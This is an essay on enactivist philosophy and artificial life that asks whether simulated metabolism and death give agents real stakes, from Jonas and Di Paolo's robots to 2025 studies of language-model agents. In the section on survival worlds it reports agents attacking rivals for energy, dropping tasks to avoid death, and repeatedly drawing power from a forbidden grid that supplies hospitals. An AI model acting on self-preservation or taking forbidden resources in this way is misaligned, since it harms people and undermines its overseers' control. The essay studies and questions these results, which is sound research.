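# Whether simulated death and virtual metabolism give agents real stakes

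## What does it mean for an agent's own existence to be at stake?

Enactivism is an approach in cognitive science that explains mind by the activity through which a living body keeps itself in existence. *Living systems*, a critique of one of the several schools that use the name, identifies that school with Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, who give a central place to the way living things produce themselves. On their view, food matters to a bacterium because the bacterium has to keep producing itself and can fail to. Programmers have given simulated agents energy budgets, needs and deaths, and some researchers think that such agents come closer to having concerns of their own. Whether these agents have stakes depends on whether what happens can be good or bad for the agents themselves, and not only for their designer or an observer.

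Even a very simple agent raises the problem. Such an agent can be a record in a computer program, made up of a few numbers that represent its position on a grid and its store of energy. The record starts with 20 units of energy. At every step the program subtracts 1 unit, and it adds 10 whenever the record's position matches that of a food item. When the store reaches 0, the program deletes the record. Without food the record lasts 20 steps, and it breaks even with an average of one food item every ten steps. If the program also moves the record's position towards the nearest food, people watching the screen will soon say that the agent is hungry or has starved.

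A bacterium in pond water also takes in nutrients, uses them up, and stops if the supply fails. At that level of description the bacterium and the record are alike, so what does the bacterium have that the record may lack? Complexity is a poor answer, since a programmer could add a thousand more variables. Mainstream biology does not help much either. Weber and Varela (2002) observe in *Life after Kant* that most biologists allow talk of purpose only in an "as-if" mode and assume that a plain factual description could always replace it. If those biologists are right, "the bacterium is looking for sugar" is shorthand, just as "the record is looking for food" is.

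Weber and Varela wanted more than shorthand, so they turned to Kant, who called a thing a natural purpose if it is both cause and effect of itself. A tree's parts make one another, and the whole tree grows out of what they make, whereas a watch's parts only serve one another. Kant doubted that science could ever explain a natural purpose without an observer's idea of purpose. The enactivists think it can, and much of their confidence comes from Hans Jonas's reading of metabolism.

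### Jonas on metabolism

Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger, set out the core of his view in wartime letters to his wife. *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944* starts with the question of what makes something the same thing over time. A particle counts as the same particle because a continuous path through space and time connects its earlier and later positions, and it does nothing to maintain that identity.

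An organism cannot persist as a particle does, by simply remaining the same, because its matter is continually replaced. A cell takes in molecules, builds some into itself, breaks others down and expels the waste. Its form lasts only because it keeps up this exchange. Jonas concluded that a living being's identity consists in continually producing itself, and that it would be dead if it ever merely continued to exist. An organism's form persists while its matter changes, which he saw as the reverse of a stone, whose shape is only a temporary state of its matter. He granted that at any single instant an organism coincides with the molecules it contains, so this difference appears only over time.

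Jonas later named this condition *needful freedom*. The organism's form is free of any particular batch of matter but needs a constant supply of new matter. In an appendix, Jonas made exceptions for DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals, which he thought did not turn over. Dheur and Saupe, in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, argue that neither is a real exception, so the biology fits his general claim better than he supposed.

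Jonas drew the consequence for machines in his response to cybernetics, the mid-century science of feedback and control. Its founders explained purposeful behaviour by feedback, as when a target-seeking torpedo senses its error and corrects its course. Jonas replied that sensing and moving do not add up to a purpose unless a centre of concern lies between them, something for which the outcome matters. His reason, quoted in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009), was that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, but an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence".

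The record with 20 units looks much more like the torpedo. If the program is paused when the store stands at 12, the record keeps its 12 units for as long as the memory lasts. The hardware maintains those numbers, and would do the same for a record with no energy variable, so the unit that the program subtracts at each step isn't used to maintain anything. A defender of the record can answer that memory is to the record what atoms are to the cell, since atoms also persist without the bacterium's help. That seems fair up to a point, but the bacterium builds something out of its atoms that would not otherwise exist, while the record in this small program builds nothing.

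### From self-production to sense-making

Froese and Ziemke admit that formulations like Jonas's are too vague to be of much direct use to robot builders. Biologists supplied more exact terms, and later enactivists added to them where they fell short.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined *autopoiesis*, or self-production, in the early 1970s to define the minimal organisation of a living thing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which must in turn regenerate the network and set the system apart as a unit in the space where it exists. The standard example is a single cell. Its metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane stops the metabolism from fatally diffusing into the surroundings. Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, suggest that a tornado or a dust devil also maintains itself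 but presumably only rearranges existing material, whereas a cell synthesises new components. They add that the distinction is less clear than this implies.

Strictly, autopoiesis applies only to chemical systems. Writers soon stretched the word to cover social institutions, and Varela complained that they were confusing it with autonomy in general. He wanted a term for what a cell has in common with an immune system, a nervous system or a whole animal, whatever the material. Enactivists now commonly use the term *operational closure*, which means that every process in the system depends on other processes in the same system and helps to make others possible. (Varela wrote "organisational closure", and many authors treat the two as equivalent.) This definition does not require molecules, so an artificial system could in principle meet it, but the system in the example record does not. Its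 energy store depends on the rule that adds 10 units for food, but the rule does not depend on the store, and stays the same whether the store holds 19 units or 1.

A system can have closure without being in danger. Suppose three subroutines form a ring, and each runs only on a signal from the one before it. Each depends on the others and enables them, but if the signals stop, nothing decays and the subroutines remain in memory. Enactivists therefore add *precariousness*, the condition of a system whose parts and processes would run down or stop if its own activity did not sustain them. Maturana and Varela knew from the start that a cell's components decay, but they held that the properties of components do not determine the properties of the whole, so decay had no bearing on what an organism is. Varela gave mortality an essential role only later, after a close reading of Jonas. Froese and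 Ziemke say that a system has *constitutive autonomy* when it produces and maintains its own identity under precarious conditions, and they consider this necessary for a system to have purposes of its own.

A precarious self-producing system has only one norm, which is survival. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) points out that self-production alone distinguishes only between alive and dead, so every event that does not destroy the system is as good as every other. By this norm, a starving cell is as well off as a well-fed one until it disintegrates. Froese and Ziemke note that fatal events cannot be bad for the system either, because once they have happened the system no longer exists.

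Di Paolo repaired this with *adaptivity*. Any autopoietic system has a range of states it can pass through without losing its organisation, which he called its viability set. When its state nears the boundary of this set, an adaptive system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away, and acts to weaken or reverse the dangerous ones before its state leaves the set. It can gauge how serious a tendency is by how much effort it takes to counteract, so it needs no view of itself from outside. With adaptivity, a cell short of nutrients is worse off than a well-fed one in a way that shows up in the cell's own activity.

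Adaptivity alone is easy to program. With the rule "if the store is below 6 and falling, go to the nearest food", the record would, in outline, detect a drift towards its limit and act before reaching it. Froese and Ziemke require constitutive autonomy as well as adaptivity, because in their view a limit that a designer writes in is not the agent's own. They derive design principles for artificial agents from these two requirements.

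When a system meets both requirements, enactivists say it engages in *sense-making*, which means it treats events as good or bad according to how they affect its own continuation. Sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium metabolises it and has to keep metabolising, not because of the molecule's structure alone. The value lies in the relation between the sugar and the bacterium, and that relation exists only as long as the bacterium keeps itself going.

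Enactivists have not settled all of this. Barrett finds Weber and Varela's notion of value ambiguous because it is hard to tell whether they kept to the older theory, which was purely proscriptive, meaning that it only ruled out what would end the system. Barrett thinks adaptivity clarifies the link between self-making and sense-making but does not remove the ambiguity. Another disagreement bears more directly on simulations. Stapleton and Froese report that some enactivists regard autopoiesis itself as necessary for cognition, while others require only autonomy, the more general property. If cognition and the concerns that go with it require autopoiesis in the molecular sense, a program cannot have them. If autonomy is enough, the answer depends on what the program's processes do for one another.

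### Froese's argument from mortality

In 2017 Tom Froese used these ideas to argue against theories that explain life and mind as computation. One can state his argument as four premises and a conclusion.

1. A living being finds itself in a world that means something to it, and a theory of mind has to explain this.
2. Events can mean something to a being only if there is an individual there, one that marks itself off from its surroundings and does not owe its boundaries to an observer's choice.
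3. A living individual marks itself off through precarious activity that can stop for good, so the possibility of dying is part of what it is to be an individual life.
4. A being that exists in this way is always concerned with something, and most basically with going on living.

Conclusion: the precariousness of its existence is the original reason why things matter to it.

Froese means that there could be no concern without death, much as there could be no island without a shore. He is not claiming that death causes concern. Jonas had come to a similar thought late in life. In his lecture *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality*, given in Amsterdam in March 1991, he asked whether mortality might be the "narrow gate" through which value entered an otherwise indifferent universe.

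Froese starts from the assumption that living beings have a meaningful world, and the evidence for this is our own experience of being alive. Critics of Jonas have objected that he projects human inwardness onto natural objects. *Encounter and Otherness* judges this criticism partly misguided, but still useful because it brings out ambiguities in how Jonas understood our encounters with other beings. The criticism applies to the fourth premise rather than to the biology. We can establish without introspection that a cell replaces its molecules, but calling that replacement a *concern* seems to require something that we know only from our own case.

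The argument depends mostly on that step from precarious existence to concern, and Froese and Ziemke had already conceded in a footnote that the step is not logically necessary. They ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the theory it supports. That makes it an inference to the best explanation, which can be challenged by rival explanations and by cases that don't seem to fit. A dust devil is about as precarious as anything in nature, yet hardly anyone thinks it is concerned about anything. Enactivists can reply that a dust devil makes no new components and does not regulate how close it comes to its own end. This is a good reply, but it means that precariousness is at most one of several ingredients of concern.

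A creature that could not die but could feel pain is a harder case, because a great deal would still seem to matter to it. Froese begins to answer this by allowing that human existence is precarious in more than the biological sense, since a person's way of life can end while the person lives on. But the more kinds of ending we admit, the less obvious it is that they all require metabolism. Froese still excludes virtual agents by requiring that the ending be irrevocable, which he thinks it never is for an agent that a programmer can switch off and restart.

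### Behaviour, stakes and feeling

Three claims about simulated agents are easy to confuse: that an agent behaves as if it cared what happens, that events are good or bad for it, and that it feels them as good or bad.

An observer can check the claim about behaviour by watching. The record with its food-seeking rule meets this claim, and so does a thermostat, on a generous reading. Stapleton and Froese grant that designers can program or evolve robots to move *as if* they were satisfying needs. They argue that the "as if" does not apply to organisms, because a living system that no longer had any needs would no longer be alive. Froese and Ziemke make the same point about a robot whose behaviour depends partly on two inputs that its designer labelled hunger and thirst. They consider it a metaphor at best to say that the robot wants to drink.

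We can't conclude from an agent's behaviour that it has something at stake, and it can have something at stake while doing little or nothing. A power cut is bad for a coma patient on a ventilator, even though the patient does nothing to keep the ventilator running.

Whether an agent has stakes is a separate question from whether it feels anything. Drought is bad for an oak, but most people who say so do not suppose that the oak minds. Writers in this tradition often link stakes and feeling more closely. *The Burden that Makes us Feel* (2026) finds in Jonas a "needy freedom" that gives life an inner side, where feeling gets its value from the threat of non-being. Stapleton and Froese think that any genuine agent must live its body affectively, though it need not have an explicit sense of itself as a subject. These writers may be right that stakes and feeling always occur together in nature,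 but one can still accept that a bacterium has stakes and leave open whether it feels anything. Froese and Ziemke do not claim that their account explains why there is something it is like to be a living thing.

Simulated death and virtual metabolism give an agent real stakes if they make things good or bad for the agent itself. We cannot tell from lifelike behaviour on the screen whether they do, and an agent with real stakes may still have no feelings.

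Enactivists who follow Jonas hold that nothing can be good or bad for the data record that represents a simulated agent, because the record does not make itself and deleting it does not interrupt any effort of its own. Their opponents hold that having stakes depends on how a system's processes rely on one another, and that a richer program could have the right organisation, and therefore real stakes, without any living matter.

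## How are simulated agents given a metabolism and a death?

The record with 20 units of energy has a precedent in psychology. Nakahara and Toda (1964), in *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4*, trace their work to a 1962 paper by Masanao Toda, the first in a series about an imaginary robot called the fungus eater. The robot mines uranium alone on a distant planet. Toda and Miyamae (1967), in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, give it the single goal of collecting as much ore as possible. It runs on wild fungi and cannot move when its stomach is empty, which they define as death by starvation.

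Toda used the fungus eater, an imaginary robot, to work out the best possible behaviour in a very simple world, so that he could compare it with what people did in the same game. In the simplest version, the robot travels along a chain of forks, and each stretch uses up one unit of stored food. With probability *p*, one branch of a fork holds a piece of ore and the other a fungus worth *a* units, and the robot can take only one of them. If it chooses the fungus, it gives up one piece of ore but can travel *a* extra stretches, on which it will find *p* × *a* more pieces on average.

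Eating therefore helps the robot collect more uranium only if *pa* is greater than 1. Suppose *p* is 1/4 and *a* is 3, so *pa* is 0.75. A robot with 20 units in its stomach should then take every piece of ore, never eat, and die after 20 stretches with about five pieces. Eating would let it live longer, but it would end up with less uranium.

The best strategy is quite different when fungi are more plentiful or more nourishing. If *pa* is greater than 1 and the robot has a fixed lifespan, it should eat until it has roughly enough food to reach its last day, and only then collect ore. Toda and Miyamae argue that survival is "no part of his single track goal" and that the robot eats only to get more uranium, even though an observer would think it was trying to stay alive. So an agent can depend on food, manage its supply well and be able to die without aiming at survival.

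### Tierra and PolyWorld

The fungus eater has no offspring or rivals, so its death has no further effects. Researchers in artificial life, a field that took shape in the late 1980s, added reproduction, so that deaths could affect the traits of later generations.

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) describes Tierra, a world of short computer programs that copy themselves. Ray, a biologist, set aside a block of memory with room for 60,000 machine instructions, which he called the soup, and started it off with a hand-written program of 80 instructions. He treated processor time as analogous to energy and memory as analogous to space.

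Each program, or "creature", has its own simulated processor, with a few registers and a pointer to the next instruction. The real computer runs these processors in turn, giving each a short slice of time. During its slices, the ancestor's code allocates a free block of memory, copies itself into the block instruction by instruction, and starts the copy running as a new creature. Only the creature that owns a block can write to it, a restriction Ray compares to a cell membrane. Occasional random errors produce variants.

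The soup would soon fill up, so Ray added a routine called the reaper. According to *Mortality*, a page of his documentation, the reaper starts killing creatures when memory fills to a set level, such as 80%. New creatures join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always removes the one at the top. An article in the University of Delaware's Messenger adds that the reaper kills either the oldest creatures or those that have made the most errors in carrying out their instructions. Ray told the magazine that without the reaper, the creatures "would live forever" and leave no room for births.

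A Tierran creature has no store of energy, so it cannot starve. When the reaper kills it, the operating system frees its protected block of memory and removes it from the reaper's queue and the list of creatures that get processor time. Its instructions stay in the soup until something overwrites them.

After that, selection favours variants that make more copies before the reaper kills them, and Ray sets no target for them to meet. His settings still affect which variants succeed. Ray (1995) explains that giving every creature a slice of the same size favours small creatures. Slices proportional to a program's length remove this bias, and slices that grow faster than length favour large creatures. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* also describes variants that exploit other creatures for information or energy, which in Tierra means code and processor time. The first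 runs produced parasites, creatures immune to parasites, and creatures that exploited the parasites in turn. Ray thought he was synthesising life rather than simulating it.

Agents in PolyWorld, unlike those in Tierra, have an energy store that their own activity drains. Yaeger, in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, describes a flat world whose organisms are coloured polygons with neural networks for brains. At every step, the program draws the scene from each organism's position and feeds the pixels to its network. Certain neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving and turning. The program subtracts energy for whatever the organism did, including the activity of its simulated neurons.

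An organism's genes influence its size, strength and top speed, which all affect how fast it uses energy. A larger body can also store more energy. To replenish it, an organism has to eat food that grows in the world or kill and eat another organism. It dies if it runs out of energy, and its genes also limit its lifespan. After it dies, its carcass turns into food.

For each organism, the program stores an energy level, a genome and the strengths of the connections between neurons. These strengths change during life by Hebbian learning, a rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The genes specify the layout of the network and how fast it learns, but not what it has learned, so an organism's learning is lost when it dies, even if it has mated and passed on its genes.

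Yaeger's program supports a population until births alone can maintain its numbers. During this period it scores organisms for eating, mating, moving, living out their full span and dying with energy in reserve. If numbers fall too low, it adds a random newcomer or the offspring of two high scorers. On rare occasions it reintroduces the best organism to date, unchanged. Once there are enough births, the scoring stops and survival becomes the only test. Some populations never became self-sustaining, and others did so without any help.

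A large run had over 300 organisms, which lived for about 500 steps on average, and could produce 500 generations in a week. Over that many generations, the energy budget shapes behaviour without being described to the organisms. Lineages whose networks steer past food die out, leaving the descendants of organisms that ate.

### Language models in survival worlds

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, to continue whatever text it receives. To turn one into an agent in a survival world, a programmer writes a prompt containing the rules and the agent's current state and asks the model for the next action. An ordinary program then updates the agent's energy, as it would for the record in the first example.

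Three teams gave simulated agents a metabolism and a death in 2025. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let agents forage, share, attack and reproduce on a grid with scattered food. In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shut a robot and two human characters in a town that no food could reach. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) placed four agents in DECIDE-SIM, a world where they draw power from a shared battery.

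| Study | Agents | Cost of living | What the prompt tells the agent about survival | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | Eight models | 2 units to move, 1 to stay; food gives 50; removal when energy runs out | The rules, with no stated goal | Apparently six per condition |
| Chen and colleagues | One robot, run by one of five models, and two human characters | 15 units of food each; missed meals reduce health; death when health reaches zero | Avoiding death is the top priority | Three per model |
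| Mohammadi and Yavari | Four copies of one model, with 11 models in all | 1 unit per turn for 13 turns; permanent shutdown at zero | Survival is the primary goal | Ten per condition, 570 in total |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates below are weak evidence about newer models. They are more useful for working out what causes the behaviour.

Masumori and Ikegami deliberately gave their agents no instruction to survive. In their harshest test, they placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Agents running GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and those running either of two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. In another test, they told agents to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When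 it led through poison that would soon kill the agent, compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while three other models still complied every time.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives models survival-oriented habits, and they even speak of genuine survival instincts. The treasure test is weak evidence for an instinct because, as Toda's robot illustrates, an agent that cared only about treasure would also have a reason not to die on the way to it.

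The attacks are harder to explain as a means to something else, because those agents had no task. But Masumori and Ikegami repeated the test with one extra sentence in the prompt, telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but their averages and deviations are consistent with six per condition, in which case GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, so that drop could be due to chance.

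Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks in the original version may reflect genuine survival instincts, since it mostly stopped attacking once the danger was only a game. Even if that effect is real, I find the opposite reading more natural.

The extra sentence left the danger unchanged, since each agent still had 20 units, lost them at the same rate and faced the same removal. The remark about the setting should have made little difference if the energy store was driving the attacks, but a large difference if the model was continuing the kind of story that the prompt set up. People also fight less fiercely in games, but someone who learns that a danger is pretend has learned something true about their own situation, which these agents had not.

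In Chen and colleagues' simulation, a robot needed three one-unit meals a day and lost a point of health for each meal it missed. The prompt made avoiding death the top priority, yet the robots died after an average of 1.3 to 3.3 days, depending on the model, with between 8 and 12 of their 15 units of food uneaten. One robot with 3 points of health and 12 units of food planned to spend the day monitoring supplies, discussing meal planning and cooking for its owner, but to eat only one meal itself. Missing the other two would have left it with 1 point of health.

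Recording errors may have caused some of these deaths. The prompt required agents to state clearly when they were really eating, and Chen and colleagues admit that hallucinations (content the model made up) disrupted the food system. For later runs, they added a routine that automatically fed any agent that was about to starve but still had food. The robots then lasted six or seven days in the ordinary runs, and the routine fed them between 4 and 11 times.

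In DECIDE-SIM, the agents took far more than they needed. Mohammadi and Yavari calculate that an agent needs 12.5 units to last the 13 turns. It can draw on the shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid that, according to the prompt, powers hospitals and homes. In the poorest setting, each agent starts with 10 units, and all four would survive if each drew 2.5 from the battery. In the richest setting, each starts with 30 and needs nothing more.

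Even in the richest setting, groups running o4-mini tapped the grid an average of 26.6 times per run, and groups running Gemini 2.0 Flash 24.7 times. In the poorest setting, the Gemini groups averaged 36 taps, which gave them 360 units to cover a shortfall of 10. One Gemini agent described 16 units as "dangerously low" on turn 5, with at most nine turns to go. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever tapped the grid, and only 45% of its agents survived the poorest setting. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the 11 models, but it explains much less than the choice of model does.

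Mohammadi and Yavari also tried giving something like guilt to two of the models that tapped the grid most. A number labelled cortisol jumps when an agent taps the grid and then decays, and while it is high the program adds a line to the prompt telling the agent that it feels guilty. A second number works the same way for satisfaction after the agent cooperates. In the poorest setting, this cut the Gemini groups' taps from 36 to 8.2. A fixed description of the feelings, included in the prompt from the start, worked almost as well, with 8.5 taps. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the changing numbers worked much better than the fixed description, with 6.9 taps against 20.8, so the timing of the message can matter a great deal. For both models, the numbers affected the agent only through the sentences they triggered.

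### Described needs and regulatory variables

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) offers a way to sort these cases by distinguishing regulatory variables from needs that are only described. A regulatory variable matters to a system's continued integrity or its capacity to act. The system tracks it, and changes in it redirect the system's attention and behaviour without a verbal prompt. A model can ignore a sentence about depletion or contradict it a moment later, but it can't do the same with a depleted battery. Zare thinks only regulatory variables give a system stakes of its own, because only then does a predicted change threaten the system's own organisation.

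Zare accepts that a loop running through text could qualify if the variable actually limited what the agent could do next, but a description alone does not show that such a limit exists.

The fungus eater's food supply passes this test fairly easily. The robot stops when it runs out of food, whatever its computer has planned, and its best strategy depends on how much food is left. Yet it would give up its life for more uranium. If Zare is right that such a variable gives a system stakes, then a system can have stakes in its own survival without having survival as a goal.

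Processor time is a real constraint in Tierra, because a creature can do nothing without it. But an individual creature can't regulate itself in response, since none of its 32 instructions lets it detect how much time it is getting or how close it is to the top of the reaper's queue. Lineages do adapt to the reaper over generations.

PolyWorld comes closer, because activity drains an organism's energy store and an empty store ends all activity, without any text about hunger. It is unclear how far an individual organism regulates its energy. An organism whose network responds to a low store would count as regulating it, but one that eats whenever food comes into view might survive just as well. Other designers tied behaviour more directly to the internal variable, as Di Paolo did with a simulated battery-powered robot, or rewarded agents for meeting their internal needs.

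In the language-model worlds, each need exists both as a number in the program and as a description in the prompt. The number is a real constraint because when it reaches zero, the program stops requesting that agent's moves from the model, and nothing the agent writes can prevent this. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026), who built their own Embodied Mortal Agent, count all three worlds as precarious for this sort of reason.

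But their definition also requires an artefact to regulate the conditions of its own continuation, and the three worlds meet that requirement to different degrees. Masumori and Ikegami's agents were good at finding food, and a lone agent running GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. Many DECIDE-SIM agents kept their power up, though with little regard for how much they needed. The robots in Survival Games can hardly be said to regulate those conditions, because they starved next to their food until the programmers arranged for something else to feed them.

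As long as an agent has units left, their number affects its behavior almost entirely through the description in the prompt. A low number rules out a few actions that use many units, such as reproduction, but the model produces its next sentence in the same way whether the agent has 3 units or 300. If a programmer printed 300 in the prompt when the true figure was 3, the agent would behave as if it had plenty until the program removed it. A starving animal, by contrast, weakens even if it misjudges its hunger.

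PolyWorld's organisms may not weaken gradually either, but their behaviour comes from lineages that survived or died out depending on their energy budgets. In the language-model worlds, no death changes the model. Even where Masumori and Ikegami's agents reproduce, the offspring run on the same model under the same rules, so selection has no inherited differences to act on. These models' responses to hunger come mainly from text about other beings' hunger and from the prompt's description of their own.

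## What did Di Paolo's self-regulating simulated robots show?

In 2000, five years before he wrote about adaptivity, Ezequiel Di Paolo built simulated robots whose behaviour was tied more directly to their internal state than that of agents in the language-model worlds. Each robot has internal variables with a permitted range, and when a variable leaves its range, the controller that steers the robot begins to change. This method, *homeostatic adaptation*, combines breeding neural networks by artificial selection with a much older idea about how animals adapt.

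### Ashby's ultrastable system

The older idea came from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics. In *Design for a Brain* he tried to explain how a nervous system could arrive at useful behaviour without a plan for each situation. He started from *essential variables*, quantities such as blood sugar that must stay within limits for the animal to survive.

An animal's senses guide its movements, and its movements change what it senses, in a continual loop. Ashby added a second loop that operates only when an essential variable leaves its limits. The parameters that determine how the animal responds to what it senses then change, more or less at random, until the variable is back within its limits. Ashby called a system with both loops *ultrastable*. For example, if a kitten walks so close to a fire that its skin temperature passes the limit, its way of responding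 to the fire keeps changing until it stays at a distance that is warm but harmless.

In the late 1940s Ashby built a machine called the Homeostat to demonstrate the principle. It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position controlled the current that the unit sent to the others, so a push on one magnet disturbed them all. When a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit stepped to the next of 25 positions, each with its own randomly chosen setting. The four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations. The machine had no way to identify good combinations in advance, so it went on switching until it reached one in which all four magnets settled near the centre.

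Blind search of this kind gets slower as a system grows, since eight such units would have about 153 billion combinations. The Homeostat also has no fatal limit, which bears on whether it has anything at stake. An animal dies if its blood sugar goes far enough out of bounds, so its adaptive mechanism has to work before then. When one of the Homeostat's magnets swings too far, it only sets off a switch and does the machine no harm.

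Ashby also imagined a mobile Homeostat that would seek out light. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015) describes a physical robot based on this idea and reports simulations in which the classic design keeps a robot within range of a single lamp. Di Paolo's robots also seek light, but they use neural networks instead of Ashby's switches.

### The robot with swapped sensors

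People who wear goggles that reverse left and right blunder about at first, but can find their way again after some days. Di Paolo simulated a much simpler case in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). His robot has two wheels, with a light sensor on each side. Lights appear one after another, and the robot has to approach each one. A network of eight neurons, all connected to one another, receives the sensor readings and sets the wheel speeds.

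The standard equations for a network of this type are

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ zⱼ + Iᵢ

zⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(yⱼ + bⱼ))

Here yᵢ is the internal state of neuron *i*, which corresponds roughly to the voltage across a real cell's membrane. The term −yᵢ pulls that state towards zero. The sum is the input from the other neurons, where zⱼ is the firing rate of neuron *j* and wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*. Iᵢ is the input from a light sensor, if the neuron has one, and the time constant τᵢ determines how slowly the neuron reacts. The second equation converts a neuron's state into a firing rate between 0 and 1. The bias bⱼ makes the neuron easier or harder to excite.

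A neuron firing near its minimum or maximum rate is of little use for steering, because its rate barely changes with input. If yⱼ + bⱼ is 0, the neuron fires at 0.5, and one more unit of input raises the rate to 0.73. If the sum is 4, the same extra unit raises the rate only from 0.982 to 0.993.

Di Paolo therefore gave each neuron a permitted range of activity. While a neuron stays in this range, its incoming connections don't change. When it fires too much or too little, they do. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, used a very simple rule of this kind:

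Δwⱼᵢ = ηⱼᵢ zⱼ p(zᵢ)

Δwⱼᵢ is the change per unit of time in the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. The learning rate ηⱼᵢ is fixed for each connection, and zⱼ is the firing rate of the sending neuron, so a silent neuron's outgoing connections do not change. The function *p* is zero when the receiving neuron fires within the permitted range, positive when it fires too little and negative when it fires too much. Suppose a neuron fires at 0.95, which is too high, and *p* is −0.5 at that rate. If the learning rate is 0.2 and the sending neuron fires at 0.8, the connection weakens by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 per unit of time. The receiving neuron gets less input, its rate falls, and the changes stop when it is back in range.

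This rule does not refer to lights or wheels, so artificial evolution had to link firing rates to behaviour. In artificial evolution, a program scores a population of controllers, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Di Paolo's score rewarded robots for approaching a long series of lights and for keeping their neurons within range.

He then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened while the robots were evolving. A robot that turned towards the stronger signal would now turn away from the light. In most cases the neurons also left their permitted range, and the connections began to change. The robots behaved badly for a long time, but about half of the controllers that had been stable over the long term eventually approached lights again. Di Paolo also found that robots could eventually adapt to drastic changes in the strength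 of their sensors and motors.

The robots therefore recovered from a disruption they had not been selected to handle, using a rule that refers only to firing rates. That makes them more than a thermostat, which can correct the temperature but can't rewire itself if someone reverses the heating and cooling controls.

### Stable neurons and bad steering

A robot can recover only if failing to reach the light pushes its neurons out of range and bringing them back into range restores its steering. The scoring in Di Paolo's 2000 experiment rewarded controllers for reaching the light and keeping their neurons in range under normal conditions. It did not require the neurons to leave their range when the robot went the wrong way, or ensure that returning to range would restore its steering.

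Iizuka and Di Paolo (2008), in *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation*, treat this as the main fault of the original method. Some high-scoring controllers keep their neurons in range even when the robot fails to approach the light. Such a robot can drive away from one light after another while every neuron fires at a moderate rate. Its connections never change, because no neuron is out of range and the controller has no other built-in standard for failure.

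The second half of the link can also fail, because a network may have many settings in which all the neurons fire moderately, and only some of these steer the robot to the light. Real nervous systems raise a similar problem. In *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*, Stolting and Beer (2025) point out that neural circuits that produce behaviour must often meet stricter requirements than a reasonable average level of activity.

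Di Paolo acknowledged in 2000 that his model left several questions unanswered. He and Iizuka later identified further weaknesses. Connection strengths tended to drift to their maximum or minimum, which left the network with fewer new settings to try. The original robots also did not adapt a second time when their sensors were moved back.

The weak link between firing rates and steering matters most for the question of stakes. An animal that stops finding food will eventually upset its blood chemistry, whatever its neurons are doing. In the 2000 robots, missing every light affects the firing rates only if a particular network happens to have evolved that way.

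### A robot with a battery

One remedy is to choose an inner variable that depends on success at the task. In *Organismically-Inspired Robotics*, which appeared in 2003 and in a revised version in 2010, Di Paolo described a robot whose essential variable is the charge in its battery. Light replenishes the charge, which otherwise drains away with a decay constant of 2500. In its basic form, a store of this kind obeys

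dE/dt = L − E/2500

where *E* is the charge and *L* is the rate at which the robot gains energy from light. With a steady supply, the charge settles at 2500 × *L*. In complete darkness, it falls to about 37% of its starting value after 2500 units of time, and to half after about 1,730.

While the charge is within its limits, the controller doesn't change. When the charge is outside those limits, the controller's parameters change at random, much as the switches did in Ashby's machine. Iizuka and Di Paolo later described an earlier model based on Ashby's ideas as a proof of concept, limited by its Braitenberg-style controller. Such controllers, named after the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, link sensors to motors more or less directly.

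In a cycle of failure and recovery, the robot at first steers towards each new light, and its charge stays within limits. Someone then swaps its sensors. The same parameters now make the robot turn away from the light, so it gains little energy and its charge begins to drop. If the lower limit is half the current charge, the robot can go on steering badly for roughly 1,730 units of time before anything in its controller changes.

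After that, the parameters start to change at random. Most of the new settings are no better, and the charge stays low. Eventually the robot reaches a setting that makes it turn towards the lights, and it begins to recharge. When the charge is back within its limits, the changes stop and the robot keeps its current setting. A poor setting may also bring the charge back within its limits if the robot happens to encounter a light, but the charge soon drops again and the changes resume.

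Di Paolo tested this design over a run of 20,000 lights. He also tried alternating the sensors between their normal and swapped positions. This is harder because a setting that steers well in one position will usually steer badly in the other, and a random search doesn't store settings that worked before. The robot has to search again after each change, unless it finds a setting that works in both positions. A setting that used only one sensor and made the robot spiral in towards the light might work in both.

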